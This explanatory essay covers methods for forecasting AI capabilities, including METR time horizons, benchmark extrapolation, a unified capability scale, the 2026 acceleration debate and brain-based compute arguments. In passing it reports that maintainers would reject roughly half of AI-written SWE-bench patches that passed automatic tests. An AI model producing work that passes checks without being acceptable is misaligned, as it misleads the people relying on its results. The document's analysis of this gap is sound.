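The law firm's manager judged the future from one model. Suppose the firm had instead run the same test every year, and the best available model had found 7 of the 100 contradictions in 2024, 15 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. All three models fall far short of 90, but the odds of finding a contradiction (finds divided by misses) have multiplied by about 2.4 each year. If that rate continues, the best model will find 51 contradictions in 2027, 71 in 2028, 86 in 2029, 93 in 2030 and 97 in 2031.

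Forecasters who extend trends accept that current models fail at many things. They think a single failure is weak evidence of how long it will last, and that the rate of improvement has been regular enough to project. They also don't have to work out why each model fails, because the trend already reflects how quickly developers have removed such limits in the past. Their forecasts can still be wrong if the limit comes from the setting. For example, the client's missing schedule would stop the firm's curve at 88.

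It is hard to find a measure that works for long enough to show a trend. Models often go from near zero to near the maximum on a benchmark within a few years, and after that the scores can't show further progress. Every model from 2019 scores zero on a test that challenges a model from 2025.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, got around this problem by measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a few seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules, takes 56 minutes. The longest tasks take around 30 hours.

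Skilled professionals attempted most of the longer tasks in the same software environment as the AI agents, with bonuses for finishing quickly and screen recordings to catch cheating. METR's staff timed the very short tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. The researchers used more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

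Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and a program marked each attempt as a success or a failure. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, which describes how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, β is how steeply success falls with length, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the part in brackets is zero and the probability of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

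Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. If the logarithms are natural, those two points imply that β is close to 1, so the odds of success are about h divided by t, the 50% horizon divided by the task length. On a two-hour task the odds are 59 to 120, or a 33% chance. On a four-hour task the chance is about 20%.

A model with a one-hour horizon can therefore fail some tasks that take less than an hour and complete some that take longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not the time the AI spends working, and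 agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Finally, the researchers plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth. From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days.

The best evidence that this trend is real comes from the order in which the researchers did the work. They first measured only models from 2023 onwards on tasks of a minute or more, and found a doubling time of 191 days. They then wrote very short tasks so that they could include GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the older models fell close to where the later trend implied. When METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks, the long-run doubling time was 196 days with both the old set and the new one. This second check is slightly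 weaker because METR reused its old estimates for the three oldest models instead of retesting them.

### From horizons to dates

Kwa and colleagues start from OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes, and project when a model will reach one month of human work, or 167 hours. That takes about eight doublings, or 4.8 years at 218 days each. A doubling time twice as long would delay the projected date by another 4.8 years, while an o1 horizon half as long would delay it by only 0.6 years. Defenders of the method therefore worry much more about the doubling time than about any one model's horizon.

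The slope depends on which models the forecaster includes. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons* gives about 3.5 months for recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used 5.5 months until early 2026, when two of its forecasters cut their estimates to 4 and 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

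The table shows how much this matters. It starts from Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026.

| Horizon to reach | Doublings needed | Date if doubling takes 7 months | Date if doubling takes 4 months | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working week (40 hours) | 1.7 | February 2027 | September 2026 | 5 months |
| One working month (167 hours) | 3.8 | April 2028 | May 2027 | 11 months |
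| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | May 2030 | July 2028 | 22 months |

The two forecasters in this example agree about every model released so far but disagree by almost two years about the last row. The gap grows the further ahead they forecast.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest time horizon that would be measured by the end of the year. The longest so far was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20. Cotra predicted 24 hours, in case progress had sped up, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. Opus 4.6 came out soon afterwards, and by March Cotra had written *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), which calls the forecast much too conservative.

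### Apollo's two-step forecast

Many people want to predict a score on a particular benchmark rather than a time horizon. The simplest way is to fit an S-shaped curve to past scores by date, as in the law firm's example, but a new benchmark has few past scores. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, a study involving the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used a measure of general ability instead. They first predicted how the best model would do on that measure at a given date, and then used the result to predict its benchmark score.

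One of their ability measures is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the one they prefer. A model's Elo rating depends on which models it beats. The ratings of the best models at each date rise roughly in a straight line. The other measure is PC-1, a single number that summarises a model's results across many benchmarks. The researchers fit an S-shaped curve to predict benchmark scores from either measure. They include weaker models in the fit, which gives them more data than the best models alone would.

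They tested six versions of the method on 38 models and six benchmarks, fitting the curves on older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. Predicting PC-1 from the release date, and then the benchmark score from PC-1, gave a typical error (root mean squared error) of 8.2 percentage points. Using Elo instead of PC-1 gave 9.5, and predicting the score directly from the date gave 12.5. But the intermediate step doesn't always help. When they started from training computation instead of the date, going through Elo gave an error of 19.7 points, compared with 11.9 without it.

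For their actual forecasts they used Elo, because ratings were public for almost all leading models. They made separate forecasts for low elicitation, meaning their own simple agent software, and for high elicitation, meaning the best published setups. This is the study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored almost twice as high with heavier elicitation. For January 2026 they predicted:

| Benchmark | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
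|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is the expert baseline) | 0.73 | no forecast |

By August 2025 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was about 75%, according to a commenter replying to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. That was 12 points below the high-elicitation forecast with five months to go, so progress was roughly in line with the forecast but not obviously ahead of it. The same commenter noted that *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, had predicted 85% by the end of that month. The 75% score doesn't test the low-elicitation forecast, because the best public scores come from setups that people have worked hard on.

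The backtest's errors were small, but some of its test periods were only two months long, so it provides little evidence about forecasts a year ahead, let alone five. Pimpale and colleagues also fitted their curves almost entirely to models that improved mainly through larger initial training. They warned that models that reason at length before answering might improve faster than these curves predict.

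### One scale for many benchmarks

An Elo rating has meaning only relative to the other models in the pool. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a scale that puts models and benchmarks together, much as a chess site can give ratings to both players and puzzles. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted the equation

score = σ(α × (C − D))

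where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty gets 50%. Two models don't need to have taken the same test, as long as other models connect the tests they took.

On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60, o1 at 2.28 and GPT-5 at 2.65. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and an α of 3, GPT-4 would score 4%, o1 25% and GPT-5 50%. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), and at that rate a model from a year after GPT-5 would score 84%. Someone who followed only this benchmark would see years of failure and then a sudden rise, even though capability on the scale had risen steadily. This is perhaps the best reason not to forecast from a low score on one test.

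Ho and colleagues also related their scale to METR's time horizons, using models that had both measurements. The horizon in minutes is roughly exp(3.69 × C − 4.58), where C is the model's score on their scale, and the fit explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of three hours, compared with METR's 2 hours 17 minutes. If scores rise by 0.55 units a year, horizons grow about 7.6-fold a year, doubling every four to five months. Extending the line from October 2025 to October 2028 adds 1.65 units, which the researchers translate into a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

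The scale treats ability as a single number, so it misses differences in what models are good at. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a benchmark that uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. To predict performance on contract review, a forecaster would still need scores from contract review. The estimated difficulty of the newest benchmarks is also probably too high, because hardly any model has done well on them yet.

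### How precise are the measurements?

Thomas Kwa, one of the lead researchers on the original paper, listed its limits in a January 2026 note for METR. Kwa thought many readers overstated the precision of the numbers. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. For Opus 4.6 the interval was 5.3 to 66 hours. Because of this uncertainty, forecast dates can differ widely. If the horizon doubles every seven months, a forecaster who starts from 5.3 hours will expect a one-month horizon about two years later than one who starts from 66.

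Kwa replies that the slope is much better established than the position of any one model. Because horizons have grown by several orders of magnitude, the slope hardly depends on whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, supports this. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Individual horizons were less stable, rising by 28% to 47% when people's failed attempts were counted. The reanalysis could not rule out that stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time as well.

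Doublings of the time horizon may not all be equally large steps. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, difficulty for AI hardly rises. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models around GPT-4's level had horizons in this range, so some of the fast growth that followed may reflect the tasks more than improvements in the models. This can't explain the growth from one hour to twelve, because difficulty rises close to steadily there.

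Measuring long horizons is also getting harder. To show that a model has a 20-hour horizon, testers need many tasks of about that length, and people who will spend 20 hours on each. METR has warned since May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks. This is a serious problem for anyone fitting a trend, because the most recent points are needed to show whether the trend is speeding up or slowing down.

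METR responded by writing harder tests. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers public models' abilities at AI research, and its full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

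### Do the test tasks resemble real work?

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They come with clear instructions, need little background knowledge and don't involve other people, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation was novel or a resource was scarce. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points.

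Defenders reply that AI systems score lower on messier tasks but improve at a similar rate. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between the start of 2023 and 2025 for both the tidier and the messier half. If this holds generally, performance on real work lags behind the benchmark but improves at the same rate, so forecasters need to add a delay but not change the slope. The evidence doesn't cover the messiest work, though, because the task set didn't include any.

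The delay can be large. In the January note, Kwa reports that horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use, where the AI has to read a screen, are 40 to 100 times shorter. At one doubling every seven months, visual computer use is three to four years behind. METR found similar exponential growth in other domains from different starting points, which supports adding a delay. The law firm would need measurements of contract review before it could use the method.

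Background knowledge also affects how to interpret a time horizon. METR had outside contractors make five real repairs to its own software, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The AI models' results fitted the contractors' times, not the staff's. So a ten-hour horizon means ten hours of work for a capable newcomer, which someone who knows the project might finish in one or two hours.

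Horizons are shorter when the required success rate is higher. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that the 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% horizon. That is a lag of two doublings, or 14 months at the long-run rate. Defenders of extending the trend can point out that the two horizons have almost the same doubling time, 213 and 212 days. But some work needs a success rate of 98% or more. If the odds rule from Claude 3.7 Sonnet applied to a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the model would reach 98% only on tasks of about 15 minutes. Kwa warns that the fitted curve may be wrong at success rates that far from 50%, and that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length.

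The most direct comparison with real work is *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), which compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI and Google's published data on their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap of that size is about five doublings, which would delay a forecast by roughly three years at the slow rate and under two at the fast one. But Naam also finds that the gap is growing. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly than the extrapolation implied.

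If that continues, adding a delay won't correct the forecast. A few months of data from one company aren't conclusive. Staff also choose which tasks to give to an agent, and if they give harder ones to better agents, the success rate will understate the improvement. Still, evidence of this kind should persuade someone who defends the forecast to change its slope.

### Can a program grade the work?

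A program can score all 170 of METR's original tasks. Developers can use such tasks for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, so models may improve faster on them than on work that needs a person's judgement. Kwa accepts this worry, and says that an automatically gradable test would have to be more realistic than the companies' own training tasks to avoid overestimating real performance.

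Some evidence suggests that strong results on some measures do not fully carry over to others. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for a speed-up around the time developers began training models to reason, and found one in three of four measures. The exception was WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setup that recent training has not focused on. METR's *Notes* describes a check on SWE-bench Verified in which the software's maintainers said they would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests.

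METR's November update included some tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored them. The staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results resemble the failures in the NeurIPS experiment, where agents did the engineering but chose poor research directions.

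A defender can accept all this and still extend a trend, as long as it measures the right thing. The maintainers' rejections mean that scores are too high, but they don't by themselves show that useful changes are becoming common more slowly. To find that out, someone would have to repeat the human grading on several generations of models. Until then, the case for a steady trend is good for work that programs can check and mostly a guess for the rest. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to how people share the chart online, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR also rejects that reading on its own page, partly because most jobs don't consist of well-specified tasks.

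### What the 2026 acceleration does to old projections

A trend continues only if its causes do, and Kwa and colleagues doubted that one cause, the growth in training computation, could keep its pace. Training computation for the leading models had grown at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2 and early 2025. They expected better algorithms to make up part of the difference, and thought that AI would speed up AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. In 2026 the debate shifted from whether the trend would slow down to how much it had sped up.

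The most striking data are about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on a private sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. The new trend line reaches a level in February 2027 that a forecaster extending the earlier trend would have expected in 2033.

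This doesn't mean that AI is becoming useful seven times as fast. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that comes next. Broader measures of ability haven't shown the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises METR's hypothesis that the measures differ because some models gain more than others from producing longer output.

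The break may also be a one-off. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem, so the gains from two years of research arrived at once. In that case the old line has dropped to a lower level and should continue from there at roughly its old slope. All the projected dates would then become earlier by about the same amount, whereas a change in slope would shift distant dates much more than near ones.

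The same disagreement has arisen over Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check that explanation.

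If every leading developer had doubled its pace in October 2025, the 1.65 units that Ho and colleagues projected for October 2028 would arrive in April 2027. Forecasters have moved their dates by similar amounts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's forecasters all expect an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress. In August, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

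The online writer nostalgebraist reads the data differently. In a recent comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress doubled in speed around 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once and then improved steadily. Anthropic may have got the same benefit later, in which case there is no reason to expect another doubling. This explanation fits the public data at least as well as compounding acceleration does, though METR saw evidence that nostalgebraist could not.

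For now, it seems unwise to commit to either the 2019–2025 slope or a new one fitted to ten months of data. A forecaster could give dates under both and say how likely each is. The old slope is probably cautious for software, since recent models have been above it. But an even steeper curve, on which each doubling takes less time than the last, depends largely on assumptions. Kwa notes that changing one such assumption in the AI Futures Project's model moves the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

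### A trend in what people and AI do together

All the trends so far describe models working alone. Kwa lists as a limitation that METR's task set includes no back-and-forth between an AI and a person. So if a model reaches a three-year horizon, it is unclear whether it could do a three-year project independently or only with the feedback a manager would give an employee. Estimating how much a model with a given horizon would speed people up also requires data on how they spend their time when they work with AI.

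A team can always hand the whole task to the model, so the model's trend sets a minimum for the team's performance, but only if people know when to hand over. The lawyers who struck out the model's correct findings did worse than the model alone.

A better reply is to extend a trend in the team's own results. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters called METR's time horizon the best single piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), they wrote that forecasting from it had "huge weaknesses", including that nobody knows which horizon would be long enough to replace a company's programmers. Their favourite method now starts from uplift, or how many times faster AI makes programmers at AI companies. They estimate how long the gain above 1 takes to double and extend that trend. If programmers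 are now twice as fast, the next doublings would make them three, five and nine times as fast. This method keeps the strengths of trend forecasting and measures something much closer to the question, but it needs reliable measurements of uplift for several years in a row.

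## The case for reasoning from how hard a task is

A forecaster can extend a trend only if the scores have started to rise. Suppose the law firm also wants to know when a robot could search a client's crowded storeroom for the signed original of a contract. If every robot on the market scores zero on this task, the firm has no trend from which to project a date.

Erdil expects most of AI's future economic value to come from tasks it cannot do yet. In March 2025, Erdil proposed asking what resources a machine would need to do these tasks. The human brain does them, so its resources must be enough.

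Two older forecasts show how much the approaches can differ. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human-level ability over the previous 20 years. At the rate they reported, human-level AI was a century or more away. In 1999 the futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at 10^16 operations per second, assumed computers would keep improving at their usual pace, and predicted human-level AI in 2029. Many forecasters now expect a date much closer to Kurzweil's.

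### What would be enough

Erdil lists four resources that together should be enough to build a neural network (a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of many connections) for any mental task a human can do.

| Resource | Amount | Where the figure comes from | Available in March 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation to run the network | 10^15 operations per second | Estimated computation in a brain | Yes |
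| Computation to train it | 10^24 operations | The same rate for a billion seconds, or about 30 years | Yes |
| A learning algorithm | Under 100 megabytes, and far fewer than 10^45 operations to find | Size of the genome, and physical limits on evolution | No |
| Training data | As much as a person takes in while learning | Human experience | Yes, for most tasks |

The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each fires between 1 and 100 times a second. If each firing counts as roughly one operation, the brain does 10^14 to 10^16 operations per second, about as many as an H100, a common AI chip. If each firing instead counted as a thousand operations, training would take 10^27 operations rather than 10^24, and developers might not have had enough computation in 2025.

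Erdil (2024) argues in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that the size of the genome limits the size of the algorithm. Storing the strengths of all those synapses would take about 100 terabytes, but the human genome holds only about 400 megabytes. Genes therefore have room only for the brain's layout, some instincts and a way of learning, and people learn the rest of what they know from experience. So evolution found a fairly compact learning algorithm, and engineers could in principle find one too.

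Erdil concludes by elimination that the missing resource is the algorithm. Leading AI systems already use at least as much computation as a brain and far more data, so they would be superhuman if their algorithms were as good as the brain's.

### A one in five chance by 2030

Nobody knows how much computation it will take to find a good enough algorithm. Erdil assumes that the answer is equally likely to lie in any order of magnitude between what developers have already spent and 10^45 operations. The step from 10^30 to 10^31 then has the same chance of success as the step from 10^43 to 10^44. Erdil expects total spending on computation to grow about a thousandfold by the end of the decade, which is three orders of magnitude, and puts the starting point somewhere between 10^26 and 10^30. The chance of finding the algorithm by 2030 is then:

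- starting from 10^26: 3 / (45 − 26) = 3/19, or about 16%
- starting from 10^30: 3 / (45 − 30) = 3/15, or 20%

Erdil quotes about 20%, then halves it to 10% in case the model is wrong. The same discount would turn 16% into 8%. Erdil thinks the true chance is significantly higher than 10%, because engineers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation and can copy a trained system instead of training each one from scratch.

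The figure of 10^45 comes from physics. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and the Earth has only so much energy to use. In an earlier post, *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil agrees that this bound is very loose. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected other estimates and added their own, which uses the energy efficiency of living bodies instead of the theoretical minimum. Here is the chance of success by 2030 for several of these bounds, before any discount:

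| Upper bound (operations) | Reasoning behind it | Starting from 10^26 | Starting from 10^30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^40 | Energy efficiency of living bodies | 21% | 29% |
| 10^41 | Computation in all animal brains during evolution | 20% | 27% |
| 10^45 | Erdil's physical limit | 16% | 20% |
| 10^47 | Animal brains, plus an allowance for luck | 14% | 18% |
| 10^60 | Simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule | 9% | 10% |

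The allowance for luck is needed because evolution may have failed to produce intelligence on countless other planets, where no one exists to ask how hard it was. Erdil roughly calculates that this adds a factor of only about 100 if evolution had to pass ten very unlikely steps, but 10^20 if it had to pass just one. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, worries instead that the bound omits the computation needed to simulate the environment in which animals evolved, and thinks the error could be many orders of magnitude. But even raising the bound from 10^41 to 10^60 only cuts the probability to somewhat less than half, so a loose bound has a limited effect.

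Spreading the probability evenly over orders of magnitude is a much bigger problem. If a forecaster spread it evenly over the number of operations instead, the chance of success by 2030 would be about one in a trillion. If the forecaster thought current methods were nearly good enough and put half of the probability in the first five orders of magnitude above 10^30, the chance would be 30%. An even spread over orders of magnitude would be sensible if we knew nothing about the scale, but we know something about it, and the calculation ignores how language models have improved since 2019.

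A commenter on Erdil's earlier post made a similar complaint, that a theory anchored to evolution's total computation would not have predicted the success of deep learning. Erdil replied that the figure is an upper limit, not a central estimate. That is a fair defence of 10^45, but it doesn't justify the spread below it. The calculation is a good reason not to dismiss human-level AI by 2030 just because current systems fail at many things, but it isn't a good reason to bet on 10% rather than 5% or 30%.

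The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", which compared the computation available to AI developers with several estimates based on brains and evolution. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that the approach held up well but its central date, in the 2050s, now looks about 20 years too late. Cotra's model implied that effective computation, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold, mostly because algorithms improved much faster than Cotra assumed. Erdil's calculation is less sensitive to growth, since each extra factor of ten by 2030 adds only five to seven percentage points.

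### Which tasks should come first

The comparison with the brain also suggests an order in which AI will learn to do things. Erdil starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines that do formal reasoning are easier to build than machines that see and move as well as a small child. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but they didn't match people at marking out each cat in a photograph until the 2010s.

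The explanation is that natural selection has had a very long time to improve animals' senses and movement, which help them survive and reproduce. Abstract reasoning is too recent for evolution to have improved it much. A skill must be both old and valuable for evolution to improve it greatly. Communication, for example, is old, but an animal gains little from being good at it when the others around it are not. Erdil therefore expects AI to catch up first on tasks where people have no highly evolved skill and AI can train on much more data than a person sees in a lifetime.

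Nobody can measure past evolutionary pressure directly, so Erdil suggests looking at how much people differ after the same amount of training. Some mathematicians may be ten times as productive as others, but metabolic efficiency doesn't vary that much between people. A wide gap between the typical person and the best suggests that evolution has done little to improve the skill, and that AI will match human performance at it sooner.

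By this reasoning, AI should automate the abstract parts of mathematics and science early, along with software engineering, novels, music, digital art and much of senior managers' work. The work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons should come later. Teachers and pharmacists usually work in person, but that wouldn't protect their jobs, which don't demand unusual dexterity. Erdil also contradicts the study behind Acemoglu's figure for exposed tasks, which treated a need for scientific skills as a sign that a job would resist automation by language models.

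The law firm's contract review should come early too. People started reading contracts very recently in evolutionary terms, and text is plentiful. Erdil noted in 2024 that many language models could read 50,000 words in ten seconds and answer complex questions about them with reasonable accuracy, which no lawyer can do. The storeroom search should come later.

### Mathematics fell early, but other research has been slower

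Mathematics has since gone much as Erdil predicted. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes six months of results, starting in May 2026, when an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In September OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and in October it released hundreds of results at once. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. This 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

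The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after several independent checking programs had accepted it.

This result supports the predicted order, but it is not a very demanding test of it. Mathematics scores were already rising quickly when Erdil wrote, so someone extrapolating from trends would also have put mathematics near the top of the list.

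The argument does less well on the rest of scientific research, which is a harder test of it. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment were poor at choosing what to investigate. The argument predicts that AI would have learned this skill early, because researchers differ widely in it and evolution has had little time to improve it. Erdil named the shortage of good data as an obstacle to automating research, but expected paid experts and synthetic data to get around it. Williams raises the possibility that the ability to solve the hardest mathematical problems doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and code, so the same models might still struggle to plan a wedding.

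AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* suggests that AI progress on a skill may depend less on how recently humans acquired the skill than on whether a program can grade the work, as it can in chess. Both explanations predict rapid progress in mathematics, which is a recent skill and one where Lean can check proofs. They disagree about legal argument and the choice of research questions, which are also recent skills but which no program can grade. The evolutionary explanation predicts rapid progress on these, and the grading explanation predicts slower progress. So far the grading explanation fits better, so a model may find planted contradictions for the law firm long before it gives good advice on whether to sign.

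The same essay argues that Moravec's paradox looks true only because AI researchers focus on the tasks they find interesting. They ignore the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, and those that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Erdil's version, which covers only tasks that a brain can do well. But a proper test would require taking a representative sample of tasks, ranking them in advance by Erdil's criteria and checking the order, and nobody has done this.

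### How far behind are robots?

Robots are behind, as predicted. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* reviews autonomous robots task by task. Companies already use them to deliver food, inspect remote sites and pick items in warehouses, where reliability is above 99%. Most assembly and object-handling tasks are still in the laboratory. No robot had tried to connect all the cables inside a computer case, and in the best demonstration of furniture assembly a person drove all the screws. The main bottleneck is transfer, the ability to cope with new objects and places without extensive retraining.

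One reason may be that the data condition isn't met for physical work. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested five robot-controlling AI models on tasks that require common sense, such as finding a covered object, and none succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task. Models with very different designs failed in similar ways, so the researchers suspected the models' shared training data was the cause. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, points out that language models could learn from the web and a large share of all books.

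Newman also describes a physical problem, which Erdil's four conditions leave out because they describe a mind without a body. A human hand can bend in about two dozen ways and has roughly 17,000 touch sensors, and no robot hand matches its combination of flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability. But Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* attributes robots' difficulties to a lack of learned physical intuition rather than to hardware.

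A recent experiment at Apple suggests that AI systems may acquire the intuition sooner than the evolutionary argument implies. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026) let Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose model, control a robot arm directly, with no demonstrations or training on the tasks. It succeeded in 104 of 108 trials on 12 tabletop tasks, compared with 49 and 30 for two leading models built for robots. When the gripper couldn't grasp a book lying flat, the system first pushed it to the edge of the table. On a simulated benchmark, the same software scored 35.2% with the older Claude Opus 4.5 and 82.8% with Opus 5.5, so progress in general models seems to carry over to physical tasks.

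The system is still slow. A successful trial took 280 seconds on average, 211 of which the model spent reasoning. The specialised models took 62 and 44 seconds on the trials they completed. Bagherieh and colleagues call the approach "not yet practical". The slowness fits Erdil's expectation that early systems would make up for worse algorithms with more computation.

Moving cubes and cups with a two-fingered gripper is far simpler than plumbing, so the experiment doesn't overturn the predicted order, but it does make it risky to assume a long delay between reasoning and physical skill. AI as Normal Technology warns about this kind of false comfort. People cited computer vision as a typical hard problem until deep learning produced a breakthrough around 2012.

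### What the method says about a human partner

These estimates all concern what a machine could do alone, so they are only indirect evidence of what a person would contribute. That contribution varied widely within mathematics in 2026. Alpöge guided the search for the Riemann proof, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites Quanta Magazine's comparison of Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

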